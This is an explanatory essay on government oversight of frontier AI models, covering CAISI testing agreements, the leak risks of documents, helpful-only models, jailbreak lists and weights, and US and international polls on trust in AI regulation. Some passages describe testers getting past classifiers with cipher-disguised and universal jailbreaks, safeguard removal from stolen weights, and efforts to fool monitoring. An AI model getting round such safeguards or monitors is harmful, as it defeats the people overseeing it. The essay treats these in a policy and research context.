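# State oversight of powerful AI systems, and public trust in how governments handle sensitive AI information

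## What do governments learn when they oversee a powerful AI system?

State oversight of artificial intelligence is a government's power to inspect, test, question, restrict or block an AI system or the company that develops it. Most of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which only a few companies can build. Officials in several countries now see some of these models before the public does, along with company documents, test results and incident reports. The United States does this mainly through voluntary agreements with developers. Britain, the European Union, California and China have their own arrangements.

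A model of this kind consists mostly of numbers. The developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through a program and gradually adjusts the numbers until the program's answers are good. The finished numbers are the model's weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model if they have enough computers. Some developers publish their weights, while others keep them on their own servers and let customers send a request (a prompt) and get an answer without access to the weights.

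Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests, such as a request for help with a chemical weapon. Training builds refusal into the model's weights. Developers often also use classifiers, which are separate programs that scan prompts and answers and block the dangerous ones. Someone who steals only the weights does not get the classifiers.

### The CAISI testing agreements

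The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small civilian testing unit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department. It is the AI industry's main contact in the federal government for testing. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements in August 2024, which CAISI has since renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CAISI therefore has agreements with all five developers that Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counted as the major American ones. The tests focus on abilities that affect national security,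 chiefly hacking and helping with biological or chemical weapons.

NIST said CAISI had conducted more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The total is not a count of unreleased models, because the agreements cover testing both before and after release. The announcement does not list the evaluations.

Developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements also support testing in classified environments. NIST did not say whether the reduced-safeguard versions are the ones tested in those environments. Evaluators from other parts of government may join the tests, and an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce gives feedback, so people outside CAISI may handle unreleased models. The announcement does not cover whether CAISI ever holds model weights, how long it keeps a model, or what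 it must publish.

The announcement came when it did because models were rapidly getting better at finding and exploiting security flaws, an improvement noted in The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. CAISI has had a harder year than the announcement suggests. By November 2026 it had no permanent leader, a budget of $10 million a year and a new name, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, fits a directive from President Trump. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reported that he had told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence".

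### From company documents to model weights

The information officials can receive about a powerful AI system varies enormously in how much harm a leak would do. Leaked company documents would generally do the least harm and leaked model weights the most, though a single page on how a developer's filters work could do more damage than a month of ordinary use of the model.

An overseer learns things from documents that no test of the model will reveal. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) sorted the useful facts about models that developers use inside their own companies into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. A regulator might ask what share of computing power goes to internal models, how long those models run without a human steering them, whether anyone has tried to fool the monitoring, and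 who has access. A large shift of computing power toward internal use can be a sign that the company is automating its own research, which an outsider would otherwise have to guess.

A competitor would want the same figures because they reveal research strategy and can expose a new training run well before release. An adversary who knows how the monitoring works can start working out how to evade it. A dishonest official could pass the file to a rival or use an embarrassing passage to pressure the company. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators who review several companies can also carry know-how from one to the next without meaning to. This could happen at CAISI, which tests systems from five companies.

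At the next level of access, testers use the model in the ordinary way, typing prompts and reading answers, which specialists call black-box access. They sometimes also see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This is enough to let them find dangerous abilities and jailbreaks (prompts that get round the safeguards) while the developer can still fix them. Testers are often limited more by time than by access. The private evaluator Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the access study by Charnock and colleagues.

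In most cases, someone who stole a tester's login would get access to the model a few weeks before everyone else, with its safeguards still on. The developer can log what the account does and shut it off. But if the developer decides not to release the model, the stolen login gives access to something the public never gets.

When a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, testers can't tell whether it is unable to help or able but declining. They therefore want a version without refusals, which the field calls "helpful-only", because it settles the question more directly. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) described CAISI's purpose as understanding what the models can do without restraints. This is reasonable because safeguards fail, and an attacker who finds a jailbreak gets something close to the unrestrained model. Without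 a helpful-only version, testers could miss a dangerous ability.

The same feature creates the danger. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who wants to carry out a cyberattack and asks the helpful-only version for assistance. The model has no built-in safeguard to stop this, so the protection has to come from logs, supervision and the choice of who gets access. Documents gave an abusive official only knowledge, and this is the first level of access that adds a new capability.

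A developer or an agency might publish a summary stating that a model gives meaningful help with a certain kind of weapon. The raw test results would include the prompts that worked and the help itself. With those results, an overseer can check a company's claims, rerun the tests and see whether the company reported only its most flattering runs. Government testers' findings have already helped Anthropic and OpenAI strengthen their safeguards. The companies let American and British testers work on non-public versions of their classifiers, and the testers found ways past them, including prompts disguised in ciphers and "universal" jailbreaks, as Charnock and colleagues recount in their paper on disclosure.

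Until the fix is in place, though, a thief could use a list of working jailbreaks against the public version of the model, without stealing the model itself. More simply, an official with a grudge could release the worst transcript without its context.

Those are flaws in the model's own defences. A capable model can also find flaws in other people's software, such as an operating system, a browser or the program that runs a water plant. These findings give an overseer direct evidence of how well the model hacks, and a list of things to repair. But the people at risk are third parties who signed no agreement with CAISI and may not know that the flaws exist. Anyone who obtains the list can break into their systems until the software's maker issues a fix and the users install it. Once everyone has installed the fix, the list is of little use. A government may be tempted to leave a flaw unrepaired,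 because its spies can use it.

Weights stay useful for much longer, and nobody can recall them. An overseer who held them could run the model on government machines without the developer seeing, test it for as long as necessary, and examine its inner workings. A thief could do the same. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an adversary with the weights can reproduce the model's abilities without doing the underlying research, remove the safeguards with relatively few training examples while keeping the abilities intact, and pass the result on to anyone. The weights would attract an abusive official because running a private copy avoids leaving a record of every prompt on the developer's servers.

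*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025. It also cited research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. The lack of confirmed cases is less reassuring than it looks, because a competent thief would not announce the theft and a victim might prefer not to disclose it.

A government can get deep access to a model, and much of the benefit of having its weights, without taking a copy of them. The access study by Charnock and colleagues describes two levels beyond black-box use. Grey-box access shows some of the numbers inside the model as it works, such as the probability it gives each possible next word. White-box access shows all of them and lets testers retrain the model. A developer can offer much of this access through a controlled connection while keeping the weights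 on its own servers. Some risk remains because a skilled tester can use the word probabilities alone to work out the model's size and parts of its design, which are trade secrets.

### Overseeing, buying and using

A government that tests a model may also buy it, and its soldiers, tax officials or spies may use it. An overseer should want to hear bad news about the model. A buyer wants a good price and a product that works, and a user wants the model's abilities, sometimes including those that the safeguards block. Information that a company gives to the overseer is also valuable to the buyer and the user, and the company may be unable to tell which part of the government is reading it.

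In Washington, the government's roles as tester and buyer of AI already overlap. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) notes that CAISI also works on AI evaluation with the General Services Administration, the government's buying agency. This can be sensible, since buyers should know what they are buying. Anthropic's position in the spring of 2026 was stranger. It had a renegotiated testing agreement with the Commerce Department, but the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and the government was planning to phase out its own use of Anthropic's tools, as Tom's Hardware described.

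### Trust and trustworthiness

Whether people should accept this access depends a good deal on the officials who have it. Trust is what people believe about an institution, and trustworthiness is whether the institution deserves that belief. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, complains that public debate focuses on trust and neglects trustworthiness. Polls are part of the reason, because attitudes are easy to count. In a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll in Britain, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said so of journalists. In O'Neill's view, such figures are not evidence of how honest doctors or journalists are. Investors wrongly trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, and some parents wrongly mistrusted the MMR vaccine and left their children exposed to measles.

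The right goal is therefore what O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, calls "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust", rather than more trust. Untrustworthy people have to hide what they are, so outsiders need indirect evidence such as audits, inspections and registers of interests. In the auditing lecture, O'Neill asks whether any such system makes the institution behave better and whether it gives non-experts something they can use to judge. A system can do the first without the second. Classified testing of AI models, for example, might catch every dangerous model but leave ordinary citizens with no evidence to judge by.

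Better evidence would not remove the need for trust. In a 2002 Reith Lecture, O'Neill argued that every guarantee is incomplete and that the question of who guards the guardians has no complete answer. Asking people for their trust may not be enough either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people may not be able to will themselves to trust another party without evidence that it is trustworthy.

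O'Neill's impatience with polls should not be taken too far, because trust has effects whether or not anyone has earned it. Burns, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of the Trust in Government measure (TGM)*, cite research that links trust in government to public acceptance of its policies and to higher vaccination rates. An honest and competent testing programme that nobody believed in could presumably lose its funding or political support. So polls are worth reading as evidence of what the public believes, though not of how trustworthy officials are.

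A person may doubt that an agency can keep a secret, that it tells the truth, or that it means well, and these doubts call for different remedies. Burns and colleagues found much the same three components of trust, which they call competence, integrity and beneficence, in interviews with 56 Canadians in 2021. Integrity included keeping promises, honesty and openness. But when they surveyed 878 people the following year, the answers were so closely correlated that they gave trust in government a single score. People may answer every question from one overall feeling about a government, or the questions may have been too alike. The survey also covered the Canadian federal government in general, during a pandemic, so its results may not apply to an agency that most people have never heard of. The three components are still useful for thinking about what could go wrong, even if they are hard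 to separate in a poll.

Government oversight of powerful AI systems poses four main dangers. Officials may let secrets leak, through carelessness or because a better-equipped attacker gets in, which is mainly a failure of competence. They may misuse what they learn for surveillance, hacking or private gain, which raises doubts about their intent. They may use their power over a model's release, or their knowledge of a company's weak points, to pressure the company on matters unrelated to safety. They may also keep the oversight rules secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials follow them. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, under Executive Order 14409. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported the following month that the White House had not released the text.

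## How far does the public trust government with AI?

Most Americans doubt that their government can regulate AI well, and a smaller majority doubt the companies that build it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 adults conducted for the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, from 17 to 23 February 2026. In the survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. The share with little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly was 59%, the same as in 2024.

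Other pollsters have worded the question differently and found much the same. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reported that 63% of 1,005 registered voters surveyed in late January 2026 lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that has barely changed since 2023. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reported that two-thirds of 2,064 adults surveyed in May thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure appropriate use of AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covered an October poll in which 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. That result partly reflects opinions of Trump himself, but few respondents thought either party had an advantage on AI.

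None of these questions mentions CAISI, and a respondent can answer all of them without knowing anything about how officials test a model. Pew did its interviews before the testing agreements of May 2026 and the White House framework of August, so its 67% can't reflect opinions of either.

### The partisan reversal

Between 2024 and 2026, Democrats replaced Republicans as the party with less confidence in the government to regulate AI. In 2024, with Joe Biden as president, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence, counting independents who lean towards a party. By February 2026, with Donald Trump as president, the figures were 61% for Republicans and 74% for Democrats. Confidence fell more among Democrats than it rose among Republicans, but the changes mostly cancelled out in the national total.

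Party loyalty probably explains most of the swap in trust between Republicans and Democrats, because the swap appeared when the new administration had had very little time to build a record on AI oversight. The Next Web (2026) cites a Pew survey from March 2025, about two months into Trump's second term, in which 54% of Republicans and only 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the US to regulate AI.

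A similar shift happened on subjects unrelated to AI. AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked Americans how much they trusted information from federal agencies. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with at least moderate trust rose from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fell from 72% to 41% among Democrats. The New Indian Express' *As midterms approach, new poll finds that few Americans trust campaigns* reports that the gap between the parties began to widen under Biden and is now much wider than in Trump's first term.

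So any American figure on trust in AI regulation partly reflects which party holds the White House. If a Democrat wins in 2028, Republicans and Democrats may well switch positions again, even if CAISI doesn't change how it tests models. Some distrust does seem to persist whichever party governs, though. Six in ten Republicans lacked confidence even with their own party in power, and in the Fox News poll only 57% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement had a great deal of confidence or some.

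Views of companies are harder to explain this way, because an election does not change who runs them. In 2024 the two parties distrusted AI companies about equally (60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats). By 2026, 53% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats lacked confidence in them. Democrats may have come to see the big developers as friends of the administration, but Pew did not ask about this, and one of those developers, Anthropic, was in court against the administration within weeks of the survey.

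### How other countries compare

In a poll of 30 countries, Americans were the least likely to trust their government to regulate AI responsibly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Stanford University's yearly collection of AI statistics, includes the poll, which Ipsos carried out among 23,216 adults from 21 March to 4 April 2025. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to do this, compared with an average of 54% and a high of 81% in Singapore. Trust was also low in Japan (32%), Hungary (33%) and Britain (39%).

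Singapore's score does not show that Singapore regulates AI well, for the reason O'Neill gives about polls on doctors and journalists. The American score also varies widely between pollsters. Pew asked Americans that same spring whether they trusted their government to regulate AI "effectively", and 44% did while 47% did not. The 13-point difference from Ipsos may come from Ipsos's use of "responsibly" instead of "effectively", or from the answer options or the samples. That difference is more than twice the rise in distrust that Pew measured between 2024 and 2026, so it is risky to treat a gap between two pollsters' numbers as a trend.

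Pew also asked people in 25 countries about regulators other than their own. The median share who trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively was 53%, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Americans trusted the EU (43%) about as much as their own government. Inside the EU, trust was high in Germany and the Netherlands and low in Greece and Italy.

Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* links people's trust in each power as an AI regulator to how favourably they see it overall. Probably few respondents had compared the EU's AI rules with China's. General distrust of government may also explain the low American figures, since Americans' trust in their government is close to its lowest in nearly seven decades of polling. All these international figures are from spring 2025, although Stanford published them in a 2026 report.

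### The Verasight poll of June 2026

A question about a real dispute might reveal more about what people think of oversight than a general question would. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) polled 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June, days after the US government had forced Anthropic to take its most advanced models offline. Respondents were told to imagine that they had to pick, and were asked "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" The US government got 30% and Anthropic 14%. The other 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

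The 44% of respondents who gave an opinion, roughly 740 people, split 68% to 32% in the government's favour (30% and 14% of the full sample). Verasight's margin of error is 2.8 points for the full sample and would be about 4 for this smaller group, so sampling error can't explain a lead of that size.

The 68% covers only people who had followed the dispute, or thought they had, and the poll doesn't show that the rest would divide the same way if they read up on it. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that Americans trust the government to judge a model's safety twice as much as they trust Anthropic. The ratio is correct, but the most common answer, by a wide margin, was no opinion.

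The order of the questions may also have favored the government. Shortly before this question, respondents had rated their concern about AI-assisted biological weapons, cyberattacks and systems that escape human control. They were then asked whether the regulations that AI companies propose are mainly meant to protect the public or to benefit the companies, and only 9% said to protect the public. Having just considered the companies' self-interest, respondents were perhaps less likely to pick an AI company. Verasight published no version with the questions in a different order, so the size of any effect is unknown.

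Anthropic was also not widely known. Only 51% of the sample had heard of its AI model, Claude, compared with 90% for OpenAI's ChatGPT, and 9% had used Claude in the previous 30 days. The result may therefore be a poor guide to how the government would compare with a better-known company.

Verasight's respondents preferred the government two to one, even though two-thirds of Americans have little or no confidence in it. The two results are compatible because Pew measured absolute trust and Verasight measured a preference. A person can think that the government regulates badly and still prefer it to a company that assesses its own work. Verasight didn't offer "neither" as an answer, so people who distrusted both sides had to choose the one they distrusted less or say they didn't know.

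This probably explains why Democrats, the more sceptical party in Pew's survey, still leaned towards the government over Anthropic in Verasight's. Republicans favoured the government more strongly, by 38% to 9%. The parties were closer together when Verasight asked more generally who should have the final say in safety disputes, with 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans choosing the government. Overall, 49% chose the government and 15% chose the companies. However, people may accept that the government should decide without expecting it to decide well.

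### Why Fathom's poll seems to disagree

Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) reports the opposite result. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent bodies to verify AI systems, polled 2,036 people from 28 August to 4 September 2025. According to its summary, 35% trust the federal government to govern AI and 50% trust tech companies.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the 35% figure is labeled. It is the share of people who trust elected officials in Washington. A larger share, 42%, trust federal agencies, which do the testing and regulating. The companies' lead over the agencies is therefore 8 points, about half of what the summary suggests.

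Fathom also had people rate each institution separately, on a scale from "a lot" to "not at all", so a respondent could trust all of them or none. It counted everyone who answered "a lot" or "some", and "some" accounted for 30 of the tech companies' 50 points. Verasight made people choose between two rivals, and a company can lose that choice badly even if half the country has some trust in it. The polls also asked about different tasks. Fathom asked who could ensure that AI is "developed with proper guardrails", a broad job in which companies obviously have a part. Verasight asked who should judge one model, and the company that built it was one of the two options.

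Most of the difference between the polls must come from how they asked about trust. Opinion of companies could also have soured in the more than nine months between them, but a survey from Anthropic (2026) makes this unlikely to be the main reason. YouGov interviewed 51,993 people aged 16 and over for Anthropic between 1 November and 11 December 2025, only two or three months after Fathom's poll. In that survey, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, and 20% trusted the federal government. Trust in companies is unlikely to have fallen from 50% to 15% in one autumn.

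Both sponsors had something to gain from their results. Fathom wants independent verification, and its finding that the public distrusts politicians and gives companies only 50% trust supports the case for a third option. Anthropic's result was unflattering to its own industry, but it supports the company's proposals for mandatory independent testing and a government power to block dangerous models. These interests are a reason to read the full tables instead of the summaries, but they don't obviously explain why Fathom found that the public trusts companies more than the government and Anthropic found the opposite.

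Three more polls help show what is stable. Morning Consult polled 1,976 adults on 25 February 2026 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, and reported the results in *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026). In *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Navigator Research let people pick three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI. Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, reports on a University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans in October. That survey also covered AI regulation, but its trust figures concern only the development of data centres. The table omits it because it measured distrust.

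| Poll | What respondents did | Government | Companies | Independent experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fathom, Aug–Sept 2025 | Rated each body on ensuring proper guardrails | 42% (federal agencies) | 50% | 56% |
| Anthropic, Nov–Dec 2025 | Said whom they trust to make decisions about AI | 20% (federal government) | 15% | 43% |
| Morning Consult, Feb 2026 | Named whom they trust on AI decisions | 14% (the military) | 14% | 22% (a review board) |
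| Verasight, June 2026 | Chose who better judges one model's safety | 30% | 14% (Anthropic) | Not an option |
| Navigator Research, Oct 2026 | Picked three bodies to regulate AI | 33% (a new federal agency) | 21% | 48% |

Independent experts came first in every poll that offered them as an option, regardless of who paid for it. This is the most solid finding in the table, but "independent experts" is a flattering label for a body that doesn't exist yet. A real one, with funders and a controversial decision behind it, might score lower.

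Surveys vary much more on whether people trust government or companies more, and the wording may be the reason. Pew asked whether the government could regulate "effectively" and whether companies would behave "responsibly", and the government did worse. When the University of Southern California asked whom people trusted to do what is in society's best interest, companies did worse. In that survey, 71% did not trust big tech companies at all, compared with 59% for the national government. People may doubt the government's ability more than that of companies, but doubt companies' motives more. Comments in Fathom's focus groups fit this explanation. One participant complained that legislators "aren't AI experts", another that the federal government is slow, and a third said companies were driven by money.

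This would match Burns and colleagues' distinction between competence and beneficence, but it is a guess based on a few polls that differ in many other ways. Researchers could test it cheaply by giving each wording to a random half of a survey sample.

Treating the government and companies as alternatives may also misrepresent what people want. A September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults found a preference for the two managing AI together, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). But people may not expect this to go well. In Fathom's poll a year earlier, 43% were confident that the two could work together on guardrails and 47% were not.

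### The polls on Anthropic and the Pentagon

Before the June dispute over the safety of its models, Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The public leaned towards the company in that earlier dispute. In Morning Consult's February poll, 47% said penalising Anthropic was government overreach and 29% said it was necessary for national security. As in Verasight's poll, many respondents had paid little attention: 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute, and only 12% had heard a lot.

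For *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), Change Research polled 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March. After reading a description of the dispute, 47% sided with Anthropic, 31% sided with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his department, and 21% were not sure. Democrats backed Anthropic by 78% to 4%, while Republicans backed Hegseth by 62% to 14%.

Three months later, Democrats in Verasight's poll leaned towards the government over the same company. The polls named different opponents, and a name can affect answers a good deal. In a Verasight experiment on an unrelated proposal to give the public half of AI companies' stock, Republican support was 59% when the question mentioned only "a Senator" and 48% when it named Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator. Hegseth's name could easily have had a similar effect on Democrats.

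The government's role also differed. In March it was a customer demanding fewer limits on a product, and in June it was an overseer judging whether a product was safe. A person could consistently want officials to check AI models and object when officials want to use those models without restrictions. The polls can't show how many people hold both views, because no pollster asked the same people both questions.

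Support for the company was strongest on surveillance. Data for Progress polled 1,251 likely voters from 6 to 8 March for the advocacy group Demand Progress (2026). It found that 53% said the government should not be able to compel unrestricted access to AI for military operations, and 66% said the same about analysing citizens' personal data. Both questions used the loaded word "unrestricted", and the sponsor was campaigning on the issue, so the 13-point gap between the answers is more informative than either figure.

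### Do people trust officials to keep AI secrets?

No pollster appears to have asked directly whether people trust government with sensitive AI information. None of the surveys here mentions officials holding model weights, working jailbreaks or lists of unfixed security flaws. The evidence is therefore indirect, and the closest comes from a survey about governments' use of AI.

In 2025 the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, asked people across its member countries how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes. It counted answers of 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10 as confident. On average, 43% were confident that AI would bring services better suited to individual needs, but only 34% were confident that agencies would be transparent about how they use AI. The lowest figure of the six was the 32% who were confident that agencies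 would protect personal information from unauthorised access or misuse. Thirty-five per cent were not confident about any of the outcomes.

Public trust in how government handles personal information is a poor guide to whether people would trust it with AI secrets. Most people have given the government tax or health records and can imagine being the victim of a leak. Few have thought about what would follow if somebody stole a helpful-only model from a testing centre. They might trust a classified laboratory more than a benefits office, or less because they cannot see inside it. The OECD found that even when asked about personal information, up to a quarter of people gave a neutral answer or said they did not know.

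In the AP-NORC survey, only 44% of Americans had at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies, which suggests that many would doubt an official statement that a model had passed its tests. In Morning Consult's poll, 53% were very concerned about the government using AI for mass surveillance of citizens. People with this concern might object to officials having a powerful model at all, however well they guarded it.

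Even if a poll asked directly whether the government can keep sensitive AI information safe, the answers might reflect people's general views of government. In an OECD survey, optimism about government use of AI was linked most strongly, by far, to a belief that the government regulates new technologies appropriately. It was also linked, more weakly, to trust in the national government. A single survey cannot show which attitude causes which, but people seem to draw heavily on their overall opinion of the state when answering specific questions. A pollster would also have to explain what information officials hold before asking whether they can keep it safe, and the wording of that explanation could change the answers as much as mentioning Sanders did.

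## Why do people who distrust government still want it to regulate AI?

Most Americans want the government to regulate AI more, but most also doubt that it will do so effectively. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 adult citizens from 17 February to 20 March 2026, found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much. In a Pew survey that began on the same day, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. If both polls are accurate, at least 32% of people hold both views, because the two shares add up to 132%.

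Support for specific powers is even higher. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 80% of adults would let the federal government block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. It also reports that 89% would make companies publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems, and 89% would require an independent review before those systems are used.

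Some of this support is weaker than it looks. The four answers to the disclosure question, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", add up to 100%, so respondents apparently couldn't say they were unsure. When Verasight did offer "not sure", in the question about who should have the final say in safety disputes, 35% chose it and 49% chose the government. Stanford HAI includes a survey in which 41% of Americans said federal AI rules would not go far enough, 27% said they would go too far, and more than a third were unsure. The question about blocking also covers only a risk that somebody has already found, so a person could support blocking while doubting that officials would ever find one.

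### Distrust of companies

People may want the government to regulate AI because they distrust AI companies even more. In Verasight's poll, 43% thought the rules AI companies propose for their industry are mainly designed to benefit the companies. People who believe this may well prefer a mediocre regulator to none.

This can't be the whole explanation, because people in Pew's and Fathom's polls trusted companies more than the government. If they simply wanted the party they trusted more to be in charge, they would presumably want the government to leave the companies alone.

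Fear of the technology probably matters as well. In the Annenberg survey, 83% of people who expected AI to have a very negative impact on the country said the government had done too little. But 43% of those who expected a very positive impact said the same, so fear isn't the whole explanation either.

Some of the most popular measures also require little trust in officials. If a company has to publish its test results, outside experts can read them however good or bad the regulator is. Blocking a model depends much more on officials' judgement, and it was somewhat less popular than disclosure or independent review, though 80% still supported it.

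### How distrust can create a demand for rules

Economists have studied a similar puzzle outside AI. In *Regulation and Distrust*, Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010) asked why people in countries with bad governments want more government intervention. They argue that when people expect businesses to harm them, even a corrupt regulator can be better than none.

In one simple model of a society, some people are "civic" and the rest are not. Anyone can start a business, which produces between 0 and 1 units of output, or ½ on average. A civic owner harms nobody. An uncivic owner, who might pollute or sell dangerous goods, does harm of size *e*, which is greater than 1 and so exceeds what any business can produce. People vote on whether to require a permit to start a business.

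The officials who issue permits come from the same population as everyone else, and they can't tell which applicants are civic. Civic officials therefore refuse everyone to be safe. Uncivic officials sell permits for a bribe of ½, the amount that earns them the most. Civic applicants won't pay it, so a business opens only when an uncivic official meets an uncivic applicant whose business will produce more than ½.

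Let α be the share of civic people. Ignoring a tiny bonus for civic owners that only breaks ties, the average result per person without regulation is ½ − (1 − α)*e*, the output of all the businesses minus the harm from the uncivic ones. With regulation it is ½(1 − α)²(¾ − *e*). The squared term is the chance that both the owner and the official are uncivic, the ½ is the share of those owners who can afford the bribe, and ¾ is what their businesses produce on average. The table gives these results for *e* = 1.5, an illustrative value.

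| Share of civic people | No regulation | Permits, with some officials corrupt | No private business at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | −0.38 | 0 |
| Half | −0.25 | −0.09 | 0 |
| All | +0.50 | 0 | 0 |

In a wholly uncivic society, every official is corrupt, but people are still better off with permits than without them. They would be even better off if the state stopped private business altogether, so they want more control than they have. With these numbers, voters choose regulation whenever fewer than about 63% of people are civic. This outcome also sustains itself, because regulation lets uncivic people collect bribes and buy permits, which gives families less reason to raise civic children.

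Aghion and colleagues compared the model with data from up to 57 countries. They measured distrust by the share of people who said "you need to be very careful in dealing with people" instead of saying that most people can be trusted. Countries with more distrust required more steps to open a business, and distrust accounted for about a third of the variation between countries. People in distrustful countries were also more likely to support government control of wages. The link between distrust and actual regulation disappeared among poor countries, partly because several formerly communist ones combined high distrust with light regulation.

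Those formerly communist countries are the closest parallel to the American puzzle. In a 2008 draft of the paper, Aghion and colleagues reported that about 81% of people there who gave an opinion thought corruption had grown since 1989. Yet support for government ownership of business over private ownership rose by about 35 percentage points over the 1990s.

The theory is harder to apply to AI. Its main measure is trust between people, which can be high in a country where few trust the government. The United States is one of the more trusting and lightly regulated countries in the data, so the theory would predict fairly weak American demand for rules. It could explain the AI polls only if Americans also see AI developers as much more likely to harm them than businesses in general. That is plausible, but the paper has no evidence on it.

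Countries where more people had no confidence in civil servants regulated business more heavily. In a survey of 28 formerly communist countries, people who distrusted public institutions such as the government were more likely to say a planned economy could be preferable. But some of these respondents may have distrusted the new government because they missed the communist one, which is different from wanting a corrupt government to do more.

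Officials in the model cannot tell who would cause harm, so honest officials refuse everyone. A testing unit such as CAISI exists to find out which AI models are dangerous, and if it does this well, regulation should work better than the model predicts. The steps required to open a business are also a poor proxy for safety tests on a handful of very large companies.

### Wanting the power but not the people who hold it

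People may want a regulator even when they distrust the officials in charge, just as most voters want there to be a president even when they can't stand the one in office. In the Annenberg survey, 77% of Democrats said the government had done too little on AI, compared with 53% of Republicans, but in Pew's survey Democrats had less confidence than Republicans in the government to regulate it. A Democrat can consistently want strong AI rules and think the Trump administration will write bad ones.

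Answers to Verasight's question about who should have the final say in safety disputes support this reading. The two parties were only one point apart on whether the government should have it, but 13 points apart in Pew's survey on whether the government would regulate effectively. Party seems to affect people's views of who holds the power much more than their views of the power itself.

Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 election, would have done a better or worse job than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said better. This 65-point gap was large but the smallest of the eight. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. Among all respondents, 24% said Harris would have done about the same on AI, a larger share than in any other area. These results may mean that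 partisan views of who should regulate AI are still forming.

Partisanship can also distort how polls measure demand for regulation. In early 2026, saying that "the government" had done too little was partly a way to criticise Trump, and some Democrats may have agreed for that reason. This doesn't explain why 53% of Republicans also agreed. If a pollster repeats the question under a Democratic president and the Democratic figure falls sharply from 77%, then much of the earlier agreement among Democrats was about the president.

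Party affiliation therefore explains well how Democrats can want rules from a government they distrust. It is a weaker explanation for the many Republicans who also lack confidence in the government and want more regulation. Fear of AI and suspicion of AI companies seem more likely reasons for them.

### Does openness earn trust?

Experiments on other kinds of government agencies have found little evidence that an AI regulator would win trust by being open, even though many people want companies to publish their test results.

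*The effect of transparency in trust in government* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues, 2013) reports three experiments in the Netherlands and three in South Korea, with 381 Dutch and 279 Korean students. The Dutch students read web pages about a local government's work on air pollution, and the Korean students read about their national government's work against identity theft. In each country, one experiment gave a full account of how officials had reached a decision, another described a policy's good and bad sides, and the third reported either good or poor results. Control groups saw no website. All participants rated the government body's competence, benevolence and honesty on five-point scales.

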